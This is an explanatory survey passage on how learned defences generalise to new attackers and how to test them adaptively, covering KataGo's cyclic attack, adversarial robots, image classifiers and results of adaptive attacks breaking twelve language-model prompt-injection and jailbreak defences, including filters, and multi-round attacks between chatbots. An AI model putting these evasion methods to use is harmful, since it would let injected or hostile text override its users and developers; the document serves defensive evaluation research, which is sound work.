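# Sample Efficiency and Generalisation in Learned Defences Against New Attackers

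## What is a learned defence, and what makes an attacker new?

A learned defence is a machine learning model trained on examples of attacks so that it will resist them. This model, the defender, may be the system under attack, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, or a filter that screens that system's inputs and outputs. The attacker is the person, search procedure or trained model that looks for inputs or moves that make the defender fail. Learned defences often stop the attacks in their training data but fail against an attacker trained afterwards to beat them. This happens because the defender needs a great many attack examples, and what it learns from them generalises poorly to attacks outside its training data.

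For language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, list the main approaches. Developers retrain the model on attacks that worked, train it against disturbances to its internal activations, or place a separate classifier around it. (They also list random preprocessing of the input, which need not involve any learning.)

### Adversarial inputs

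An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input designed to make a machine learning system make a mistake. The best-known cases are images. For example, small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites this case and several others.

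In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. Here the adversarial input is a sequence of legal moves. In the "cyclic attack" on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo doesn't rescue the ring, though it has many chances to. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

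Attacks on language models take two main forms. A jailbreak is a prompt in which a user tries to make the model give a response it is meant to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call this form "indirect".) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a jailbreaker is a user acting against the developer's intent, while a prompt injection is written by an outsider acting against the user, perhaps to steal files or send emails in the user's name.

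### Threat models and attack success

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model.

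Attackers differ in their goals and in what they know about the model. Some want any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware needs a detector to classify it as harmless. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, whereas a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The attack on the Go program KataGo falls in between. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* assumes that the attacker can show KataGo any board position and receive its move, but cannot see its weights.

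Limits on what an attacker can change are easy to define for images but hard to define for text. A typical rule for images is that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which keeps the altered picture close to the original. No comparable rule exists for a chatbot, because any text could be an attack. Rando and colleagues consider this one reason why language models are harder to defend, and note that even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

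The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For classifiers, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. For free-form answers, it uses a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the response did what the attacker wanted.

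An attack's success rate means little unless we also know the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested language models of three sizes from one family against an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a harmful suffix. The attack succeeded at similar rates on all three, but breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that its average error on typical inputs is small. Adversarial training adjusts it so that its average error is small after an attacker has altered those inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this in the form that most later work uses:

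min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer for it.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input. The threat model fixes which changes are allowed.
- f_θ is the defender, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how wrong its answer is on the altered input.
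- "Max over allowed δ" picks the most damaging change for that one input. This is the attacker's problem.
- E takes the average over the inputs the defender is likely to receive.
- "Min over θ" picks the parameters that make this average as small as possible. This is the developer's problem.

For text, "x + δ" is only shorthand for the input after the attacker alters it. In Go, the attacker chooses a way of playing.

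If the worst allowed change in the formula does little damage, then so does every other allowed change, including those nobody has thought of. But this guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which no one can compute in practice. Developers instead run an attack procedure and train on whatever it returns. One simple procedure for images nudges every pixel once, in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the allowed limits after each. Mądry and colleagues describe both as attempts to solve the inner maximisation problem. Training therefore minimises the loss against the attacks that the chosen procedure finds, which can never exceed the true worst-case loss and may be far below it.

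How far an attack falls short of the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause, depends on the domain. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that similar methods could not do much more harm. They could not rule out isolated changes that do. The approximation is looser for language models because text comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot nudge a sentence slightly in a harmful direction. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in 2025. A developer who trains against such an attack may be minimising a loss quite far from the inner maximum.

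### Three meanings of "new"

Researchers often report that a defence does or does not hold against "new" attacks. The word covers at least three situations.

**A new instance of a known attack** uses the same idea with different details, such as a cyclic attack with a differently shaped ring or a familiar injection that has been reworded.

**A new attack family** uses a different method from earlier attacks. KataGo's developer trained the Go program on cyclic positions, in which stones form a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then reported an attack without a ring, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones.

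The line between a new instance of a known attack and a new family of attacks is not always clear. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, used four families of attack to train a small model that picks one option from a list, then tested it on families they had held back. Some of the held-back attacks were sentences, such as false claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer. These succeeded 33% of the time against a control model and 3% against the trained one. Others used unusual characters or irrelevant filler text, and their success rate fell only from 25% to 20%, even though the training data had included some character noise and filler. All of these families were nominally new, but the sentences behaved like new instances of something the model had already learned, that a sentence naming one of the options may be a trick. This was one small model on synthetic data, so the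 percentages may not carry over to other systems. Still, it seems likely that whether an attack counts as "similar" depends on what the defender has learned, and that a researcher's categories are only a rough guide to this.

**A freshly trained attacker** is new because it is trained against the defender after the defender has been finished and frozen. The result may be a variant of an old attack or something nobody has seen. It is one kind of adaptive attack, which is any attack designed or optimised against the defence under test, including one that a person refines by hand. A fixed attack, by contrast, is chosen beforehand and does not change in response to the defence. A prompt from a fixed set is written once, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, whereas an attacker who reads the replies and revises can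 learn where the defence fails.

Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark. When Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to find attacks against it on the same benchmark, the rate rose to 96%.

A single test can also combine these meanings of "new". *CoDeL* (2026) evaluated a defence on two sets of prompt injections that were absent from its training and optimised against it, and reported attack success rates of about 8% and 12%. Passing such a test is better evidence than passing one with unseen but fixed attacks. A failure would be harder to interpret, since either the unfamiliar content or the optimisation could have caused it.

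### Efficiency, generalisation and the last half per cent

Sample efficiency is how few attack examples a defender needs to reach a given level of robustness, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to do so. Generalisation to unseen attacks is resistance to attacks unlike those used in training.

Suppose that attacks on a defender come in 100 equally common types, that the developers train it on 100 attacks drawn at random, and that each example protects only against its own type. Each draw has a 0.99 probability of missing a given type, so the probability that all 100 draws miss it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. On average, then, about 37% of the types are absent from the training data, and training gives the defender no protection against them.

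If the types fall into 20 groups of five similar ones, and the defender generalises from one example to its whole group, the chance that a given type stays exposed after 100 examples drops to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Without generalisation, the developers would need about 510 examples to get that far, so generalisation makes the defender about five times as sample-efficient.

A defender that generalises better can need fewer examples but more computation to train. If the model that generalises takes ten times as much computation per example, training it on 100 examples takes as much as training the simpler model on 1,000, and the simpler model needed only 510. Howe and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total.

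The 0.6% exposure is an average over many possible training runs. In about 89% of runs, the 100 examples cover all 20 groups and nothing gets through. In the other 11%, at least one whole group of five types is open. An attacker who picks a type at random will rarely succeed. One who works through the list will find any open group within 100 tries and can then use it every time, so whether an open group exists matters far more to this attacker than how large it is.

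Real attack spaces are also far larger than 100 types. If 0.6% of a million types still worked, an attacker would have 6,000 to find, and blind guessing would hit one within 500 tries about 95% of the time. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should usually need fewer. Random testing by the developers can miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who searches for it may well succeed.

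Measurements show the same effect. Against the model that Khan and P had trained on all four families, held-back attack strings succeeded 5% of the time on average. When the attacker could choose the best of ten strings for each item, success rose to 26%, and with all 34 strings it reached 58%. The defender was the same throughout, and none of the strings had been optimised against it. A trained attacker could presumably do better.

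The calculation above also assumed that the training attacks were random draws. If an attack procedure kept producing the same ten types, a defender that does not generalise would never learn to stop the other 90, however many examples it trained on. Tseng and colleagues, who trained new attackers against several defended Go programs and beat all of them, identified similar problems. They named "efficient generalization of defenses, and diversity in training" as two key gaps. In the example, closing these gaps would mean that the defender learns to stop more types from each attack it sees, and that the attacks it sees are spread over more types. They treat the two as complementary, and progress on either would leave a new attacker with fewer weaknesses to find.

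## How is a defence tested against a freshly trained attacker?

Researchers freeze the finished defender, train an attacker to beat it, and count how often that attacker succeeds on new trials. Attacks that worked on other defenders often fail where one made for the target would succeed, so reusing them takes less work but is a weaker test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved 62 successful attacks on three commercial language models and replayed each against all three. The attacks worked in 67% of replays on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% on the other two.

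### The procedure

In an early version of the test, described in *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that control simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The programs had trained against earlier versions of their opponents, a method intended to make them robust.

Freezing the defender stops its parameters from changing. The defender then becomes part of the attacker's environment, like the floor or gravity, and only the attacker is still learning. This means ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward, can search for a winning strategy. Gleave and colleagues add that freezing the defender matches practice, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing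 it.

If the developers change the defence after seeing the results, they need a new attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Neither is a fair test once developers have tuned the model to it. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot may not be able to keep it unchanged during the test. Companies often update their models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot be sure which version they attacked.

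A language model with fixed parameters can still have a memory of the conversation, so testers have to decide whether the defender keeps a record of earlier attempts. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when each attempt took place in a fresh session. The same attacker won 17 of 54 when the defender had access to the earlier attempts. A real attacker can often open a new session, so the fresh-session figure is probably safer to rely on.

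The next step is to specify what access the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access into two levels, depending on whether the attacker sees the model's output probabilities or only its outputs. Gleave and colleagues let their attackers see only the defender's actions, but with no limit on how often.

An attack can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. For example, a defence called MELON runs a language model twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the model takes the same actions both times, MELON concludes that a prompt injection caused them. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker wasn't told how it works, and in 95% when the attacker was. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design, since designs tend to leak.

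The attacker also needs a starting point. Gleave and colleagues started theirs from random parameters, which favours no known strategy but means the attacker must learn everything. Starting from an attacker that beat an earlier defender saves work, but may lead to similar attacks. To find more varied attacks, Tseng and colleagues started some of their Go attackers from an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the cyclic attack emerged. When the attacker is itself a language model, its own safety training can interfere with the attack. Nasr and colleagues avoided this in their reinforcement learning attack by using a model with no such training.

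The amount of training or querying allowed to attackers varies widely. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the defenders' training. They chose this number after seeing that further training brought little improvement. Nasr and colleagues allowed one of their automated attacks up to 800 queries per scenario.

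The attacker then trains by repeatedly proposing an attack, receiving a score, and using the score to make better proposals. A score that records only success or failure helps little at the start, when every attempt fails. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade some of the attacks from 1 to 10, so that the search could build on attacks that nearly worked. Another solution is a curriculum, in which the attacker first faces a weakened defender. Tseng and colleagues usually moved to a stronger version of the defender once the attacker was winning 75% of its games.

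After training, the researchers select a checkpoint to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each defender, from different random starting points, and kept the best. A real attacker would do the same, but the best score is partly luck. If an attacker's true success rate is 10% at each of 20 checkpoints, and the researchers test each checkpoint 20 times, there is a 59% chance that at least one will succeed in 25% or more of its trials. The researchers therefore need to retest the chosen attacker on new trials. Gleave and colleagues used 1,000 games for each pairing.

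Finally, the researchers plot success against the computation or the number of queries that the attacker used. This shows whether the attacker had stopped improving and how hard the weakness was to find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained attackers in a small poker game against a player that always folds and against a much more sophisticated one. A perfect attacker would win almost exactly the same amount from each, but the trained attacker took longer to learn to beat the sophisticated player, a difference that the final scores alone would not have shown.

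### What a failed attack shows

The exploitability of a player is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, when it meets the opponent best suited to beating it. For a single defender in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, we can write this as

exploitability(π) = max over a of u(a, π) − v

Here π is the defender's strategy, a is any attacker, and u(a, π) is the attacker's average result against that defender. The last term, v, is the average result the best attacker would get against a perfect defender. An attacker that reaches the maximum is a "best response" to the defender.

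Researchers have computed the best response exactly in some games, including a form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points. Go has around 10^170, too many to compute it exactly. Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker, which they call an approximate best response. A trained attacker can do no better than the exact best response, so its result gives a lower bound on exploitability.

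Suppose a trained attacker wins 90% of its Go games against the defender and plays both colours equally often. Two perfect players would each win half, so the defender's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. If the attacker wins only 20%, the same calculation gives a lower bound of minus 30 points, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs built on the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then trained the attacker on a curriculum, first against a version of the defender that ran a single simulation before each move, then against versions that ran 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. With only the attacker's training changed, its win rate against the same full-strength programs rose to around 90%.

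Before the curriculum, the attack method had recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the defender's exploitability in seven small games where the exact exploitability was known. A method can work well on small problems and still miss most of the weakness in a large one.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. No attack would succeed against a perfect defender, so v is zero, and exploitability is the highest success rate that any attacker within the threat model could reach. The reasoning also applies to the kind of robustness that Tseng and colleagues define as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at a given rate. A successful attack shows that this minimum is no higher than the computation the attacker used, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower bound, because a more efficient method may exist.

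A failed attack is better evidence that a defence works if the same method has succeeded elsewhere. An attack that breaks the undefended model every time but fails against the defended one can at least find weaknesses of that general kind. If it also does poorly against the undefended model, its failure against the defended one may have nothing to do with the defence.

### From robots to image classifiers

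In the running game, the attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained learned to collapse on the ground in contorted positions. The runner could easily have gone past, but it fell over. These attackers won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so seeing the attacker was causing it to fail. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

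The researchers then retrained the runner against this attacker, whose win rate fell to around 10%. Next they froze the retrained runner and trained a new attacker, which won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. A test using only the first attacker would have missed this and made the defence look fairly good. Gleave and colleagues saw some hope in the result, because the new attacker had to interfere with the runner physically and could no longer win merely by confusing it. They suggested that more rounds of retraining, with a wider range of attackers, might protect against more of them.

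The attacks worked less well against two of the three defenders in a sumo wrestling game. The attackers trained against them won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. These two defenders may have been more robust, or the training may have failed to find a weakness.

Researchers who study image classifiers had meanwhile come to expect adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of proposed defences that came with such a test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. They cut the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the developers had claimed, and most were no more robust than an ordinary classifier.

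Many of the developers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to a different defence. Others had given the attacker the wrong goal. An image attack tries to raise the loss, but in several of the tests an attacker could have reached the highest possible loss and still failed to fool the classifier.

Some defences also make the attacker's search harder without removing the weakness. One of the thirteen, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump abruptly, so the slope of the loss gives an attack no useful direction. Images that fool the network may still exist, and a trial-and-error attack may find them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend trying several search methods.

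They needed no new techniques for this, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had used. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they are right, an off-the-shelf attack can show that a defence is weak, but its failure is poor evidence that the defence is strong.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences for image classifiers and finds that adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, though it makes models less accurate on ordinary images and its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

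### Twelve defences for language models

In an October 2025 paper that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues argued that language model researchers had forgotten these lessons. They said most developers were testing their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic automated attacks that used little compute. They took twelve published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

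They used four kinds of search:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal parameters to estimate which changes to the text will help. They tried it on only one defence.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes attacks, sees how the defended system responds, and has its own parameters updated. This is a freshly trained attacker in the strict sense.
- The evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of promising attacks and asks a language model, whose parameters stay fixed, to improve on them.
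- Human attackers wrote attacks by hand in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The tests used different benchmarks and models, so it is not a ranking.

| Type | Defence | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Evolutionary search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Evolutionary search | 95% |
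| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Evolutionary search | 71% |
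| Secret knowledge | MELON | Evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. These defences blocked some fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked when the defences were present and when they were absent.

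The three training defences are the most relevant here. Their developers generated attacks in advance, using both rules and optimisation, and trained the model to resist them. The new attackers often succeeded by imitating messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks throughout training did help image classifiers, but only against the kind of attack included in the search.

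Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the model fails to repeat it. The reinforcement learning attacker made almost no progress against this defence until midway through training, when it found a few attacks that partly worked and then improved quickly. A researcher who stopped training before that point could have concluded that Data Sentinel was robust.

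The results also depended on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. The evolutionary search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and the defended model in 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, which seems likely, but they did not test it. Because the search could not fully break the undefended model, it is hard to say how much the defences contributed to the lower figures.

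Human attackers beat every challenge in the competition. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. As a group, people also needed fewer queries. This comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the other two who attempted them all did worse than the search. Even so, people found attacks that the search missed, in some scenarios where a tester relying on an automated test alone would have concluded that the defence held.

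### One attempt or fifteen

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model, the defender, has a task to do and a rule not to break, such as keeping a password secret. Another language model plays the attacker. It has up to 15 rounds to succeed and sees how the defender responded to each attempt, so it can adapt without any change to its parameters.

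Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds was not enough to find the limit.

Some of this increase could come from luck, since 15 attempts offer more chances than one. To check, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the defender's replies. It won none of 36 contests, while the normal attacker won 13 of 36 with the same number of attempts. In these scenarios, at least, the attacker's success depended on learning from the defender's replies.

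Different attackers also found different weaknesses. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best single attacker did, though they used three times as many contests. Results also varied widely between scenarios. Claude and GPT had similar overall rates, but in the password scenario attackers beat Claude in 9 of 15 contests and GPT in 1 of 15.

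Adding a paragraph to the defender's instructions that told it to trust the original task over later contradictions helped in one scenario but not in another. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores for a scientific paper, the attacker's successes fell from 13 in 45 to none. In the password scenario, they stayed at 18 in 45.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that an attacker fails in all of 100 independent trials. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual way to put a limit on it is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which Tseng and colleagues also use for their Go results. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is the rate p at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of just 2.5%:

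(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

The data are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3.6%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 trials without a success. Smaller tests give much higher limits. Most pairings in the main experiment of Jain and colleagues had five contests per scenario, and no successes in five is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%. For the forged-scores scenario, with no successes in 45, the limit is about 8%.

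Low rates matter because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. At the 3.6% limit from the first example, it would be 97.5%. So a defender that survives 100 attempts in a test might still be almost certain to fall in the next 100.

Both calculations assume independent trials, but real trials often aren't independent. If 1% of scenarios are breakable on every attempt and the rest never are, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of producing any success. An attacker that learns from its failures, however, can do much better than the calculation suggests. Repeated trials on the same scenario can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 100 failures came from ten attempts on each of ten scenarios, and attempts on the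 same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the test has closer to ten independent trials than 100. With ten, the upper limit is 31%.

When researchers test a defence with several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each input and then averaging over all inputs. If one attack works on half of the inputs and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but this method gives the correct figure of 100%, because an attacker who can use both succeeds on every input.

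These intervals describe how often this attacker would succeed on similar cases, and they do not account for the chance that a better attacker exists. A very large test with a weak attacker therefore gives a precise estimate of that attacker's success rate but does not show how often a stronger one would succeed.

### Stuck attackers, bad judges and useless defenders

An attacker can settle on a poor strategy and stop improving, which makes the defender look strong. Tseng and colleagues suspect this happened with some of their Go attackers, because a later attacker beat the defenders that had seemed to resist. An attack success rate that levels off as computation increases is therefore weaker evidence of a strong defence than it looks. Running the attack several times from different starting points helps. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of their evolutionary search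 and expect that more runs would have improved its results.

Scoring causes other errors, and Rando and colleagues describe several that occur when language models are used as judges. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool both the defender and the judge, so the judge fails to record a real success. And if the defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have counted and get a near-perfect score, even if other harmful answers get through.

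Attackers trained to maximise a score can also exploit flaws in it. In one test of StruQ, the attacker could choose both the target phrase for the model to produce and the text around it. It learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but gave little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

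Fixed rules also produce errors. The checks used by Jain and colleagues can miss a secret that the defender reveals while refusing. An earlier summary of their results gave success rates of 8.3%, 11.1% and 19.0% over 15 rounds, which amounts to 13 more successes than in the later version. Both versions report 945 contests, so the most likely explanation is a change in scoring. The difference is small, but larger than the gap between Claude and GPT in the later figures.

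A defender that refuses every request will never fail a security test, so researchers also need to measure how well it does ordinary work. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an assistant using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its users' tasks with no defence and 39% with either the Protect AI filter or PIGuard. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the four filters, but it might well lose that advantage if its developers adjusted it to let more ordinary work through.

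The choice of cases can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. Jain and colleagues noticed the password weakness in Claude because it stood out among 21 scenarios. Results that stand out are often partly luck, so the researchers ran new contests. Attackers succeeded in 30 of 60, somewhat below the original 9 of 15 but far above the 6 of 60 for GPT.

Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences in which the assistant plans all of its actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so the researchers' attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios they had chosen. These defences work only for some tasks, since an assistant often has to read a message before it can plan what to do. A fair test would need scenarios where the untrusted text can influence the plan.

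## What happened when defended Go programs faced new attackers?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won 97% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo. The amount of search KataGo did, 4,096 "visits" per move, makes it far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against programs defended in three different ways. The new attackers beat every defended program, though some won only when the program searched fairly little. All but one used a variant of the attack the developers already knew about.

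### Why Go looked favourable

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be one of the easier domains for building a robust system. The best Go programs play much better than people, so their mistakes are unlikely to come from a general lack of skill. An attacker also has few options. On each turn it can pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can type anything.

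Go is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Image classifiers that resist attacks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, but a Go program can in principle resist attacks without playing worse in ordinary games, since perfect play would work against strange opponents as well as normal ones. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so every version trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

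Finally, the developers knew what they had to fix. People can learn to carry out the cyclic attack, in which the attacker captures a ring of KataGo's stones, and can easily teach a beginner to stop it. It seemed reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could learn to stop it too.

### Visits and rings

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. The program uses these estimates to build a tree of possible continuations. Each visit is one trip down the tree, which usually ends by adding a new position for the network to evaluate. More visits make the search more thorough but slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to be superhuman. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

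Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group removes that group from the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe.

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, with more of the attacker's stones outside the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the inside group, as an amateur easily would, but it plays elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

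An ordinary Go program assumes, when it searches, that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker instead queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could steer towards positions where KataGo replied badly. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or about 10% of the computation used to train KataGo.

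Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack after defending KataGo against an earlier attacker. That attacker had tricked the program into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They added a rule that forbade such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. Running the same training method against the patched program produced the cyclic attack.

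More search helped KataGo somewhat. At ten million visits per move, the attacker won 36 of 50 games (72%), though with so few games the true rate could be about 58% to 84%. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

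### Three definitions of robustness

Go has no equivalent of the pixel limits that researchers use for images, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of their own.

A Go program is human-robust if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would have avoided. More precisely, suppose an all-knowing observer could hand any of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill, without saying what is coming. If the human would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The observer chooses the moment because the human would otherwise have to guess where the program is weak. The better result must be intentional because a human might escape a trap without seeing it, as some beginners might by habitually rushing to capture stones that are already lost.

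Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the defender. A program wins half of its games against a copy of itself, so training an attacker to win half its games never requires more computation than training the defender did. It is therefore natural to express the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's.

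Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. The baseline is the same program playing against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs many more search visits to beat the attacker than to beat its own copy, extra search is a poor way to correct the mistakes the attacker exploits.

### Win rates against the defended programs

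The table gives the main results. The attackers used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column counts all the training that went into an attacker, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits per move) | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, June 2022) | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
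| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
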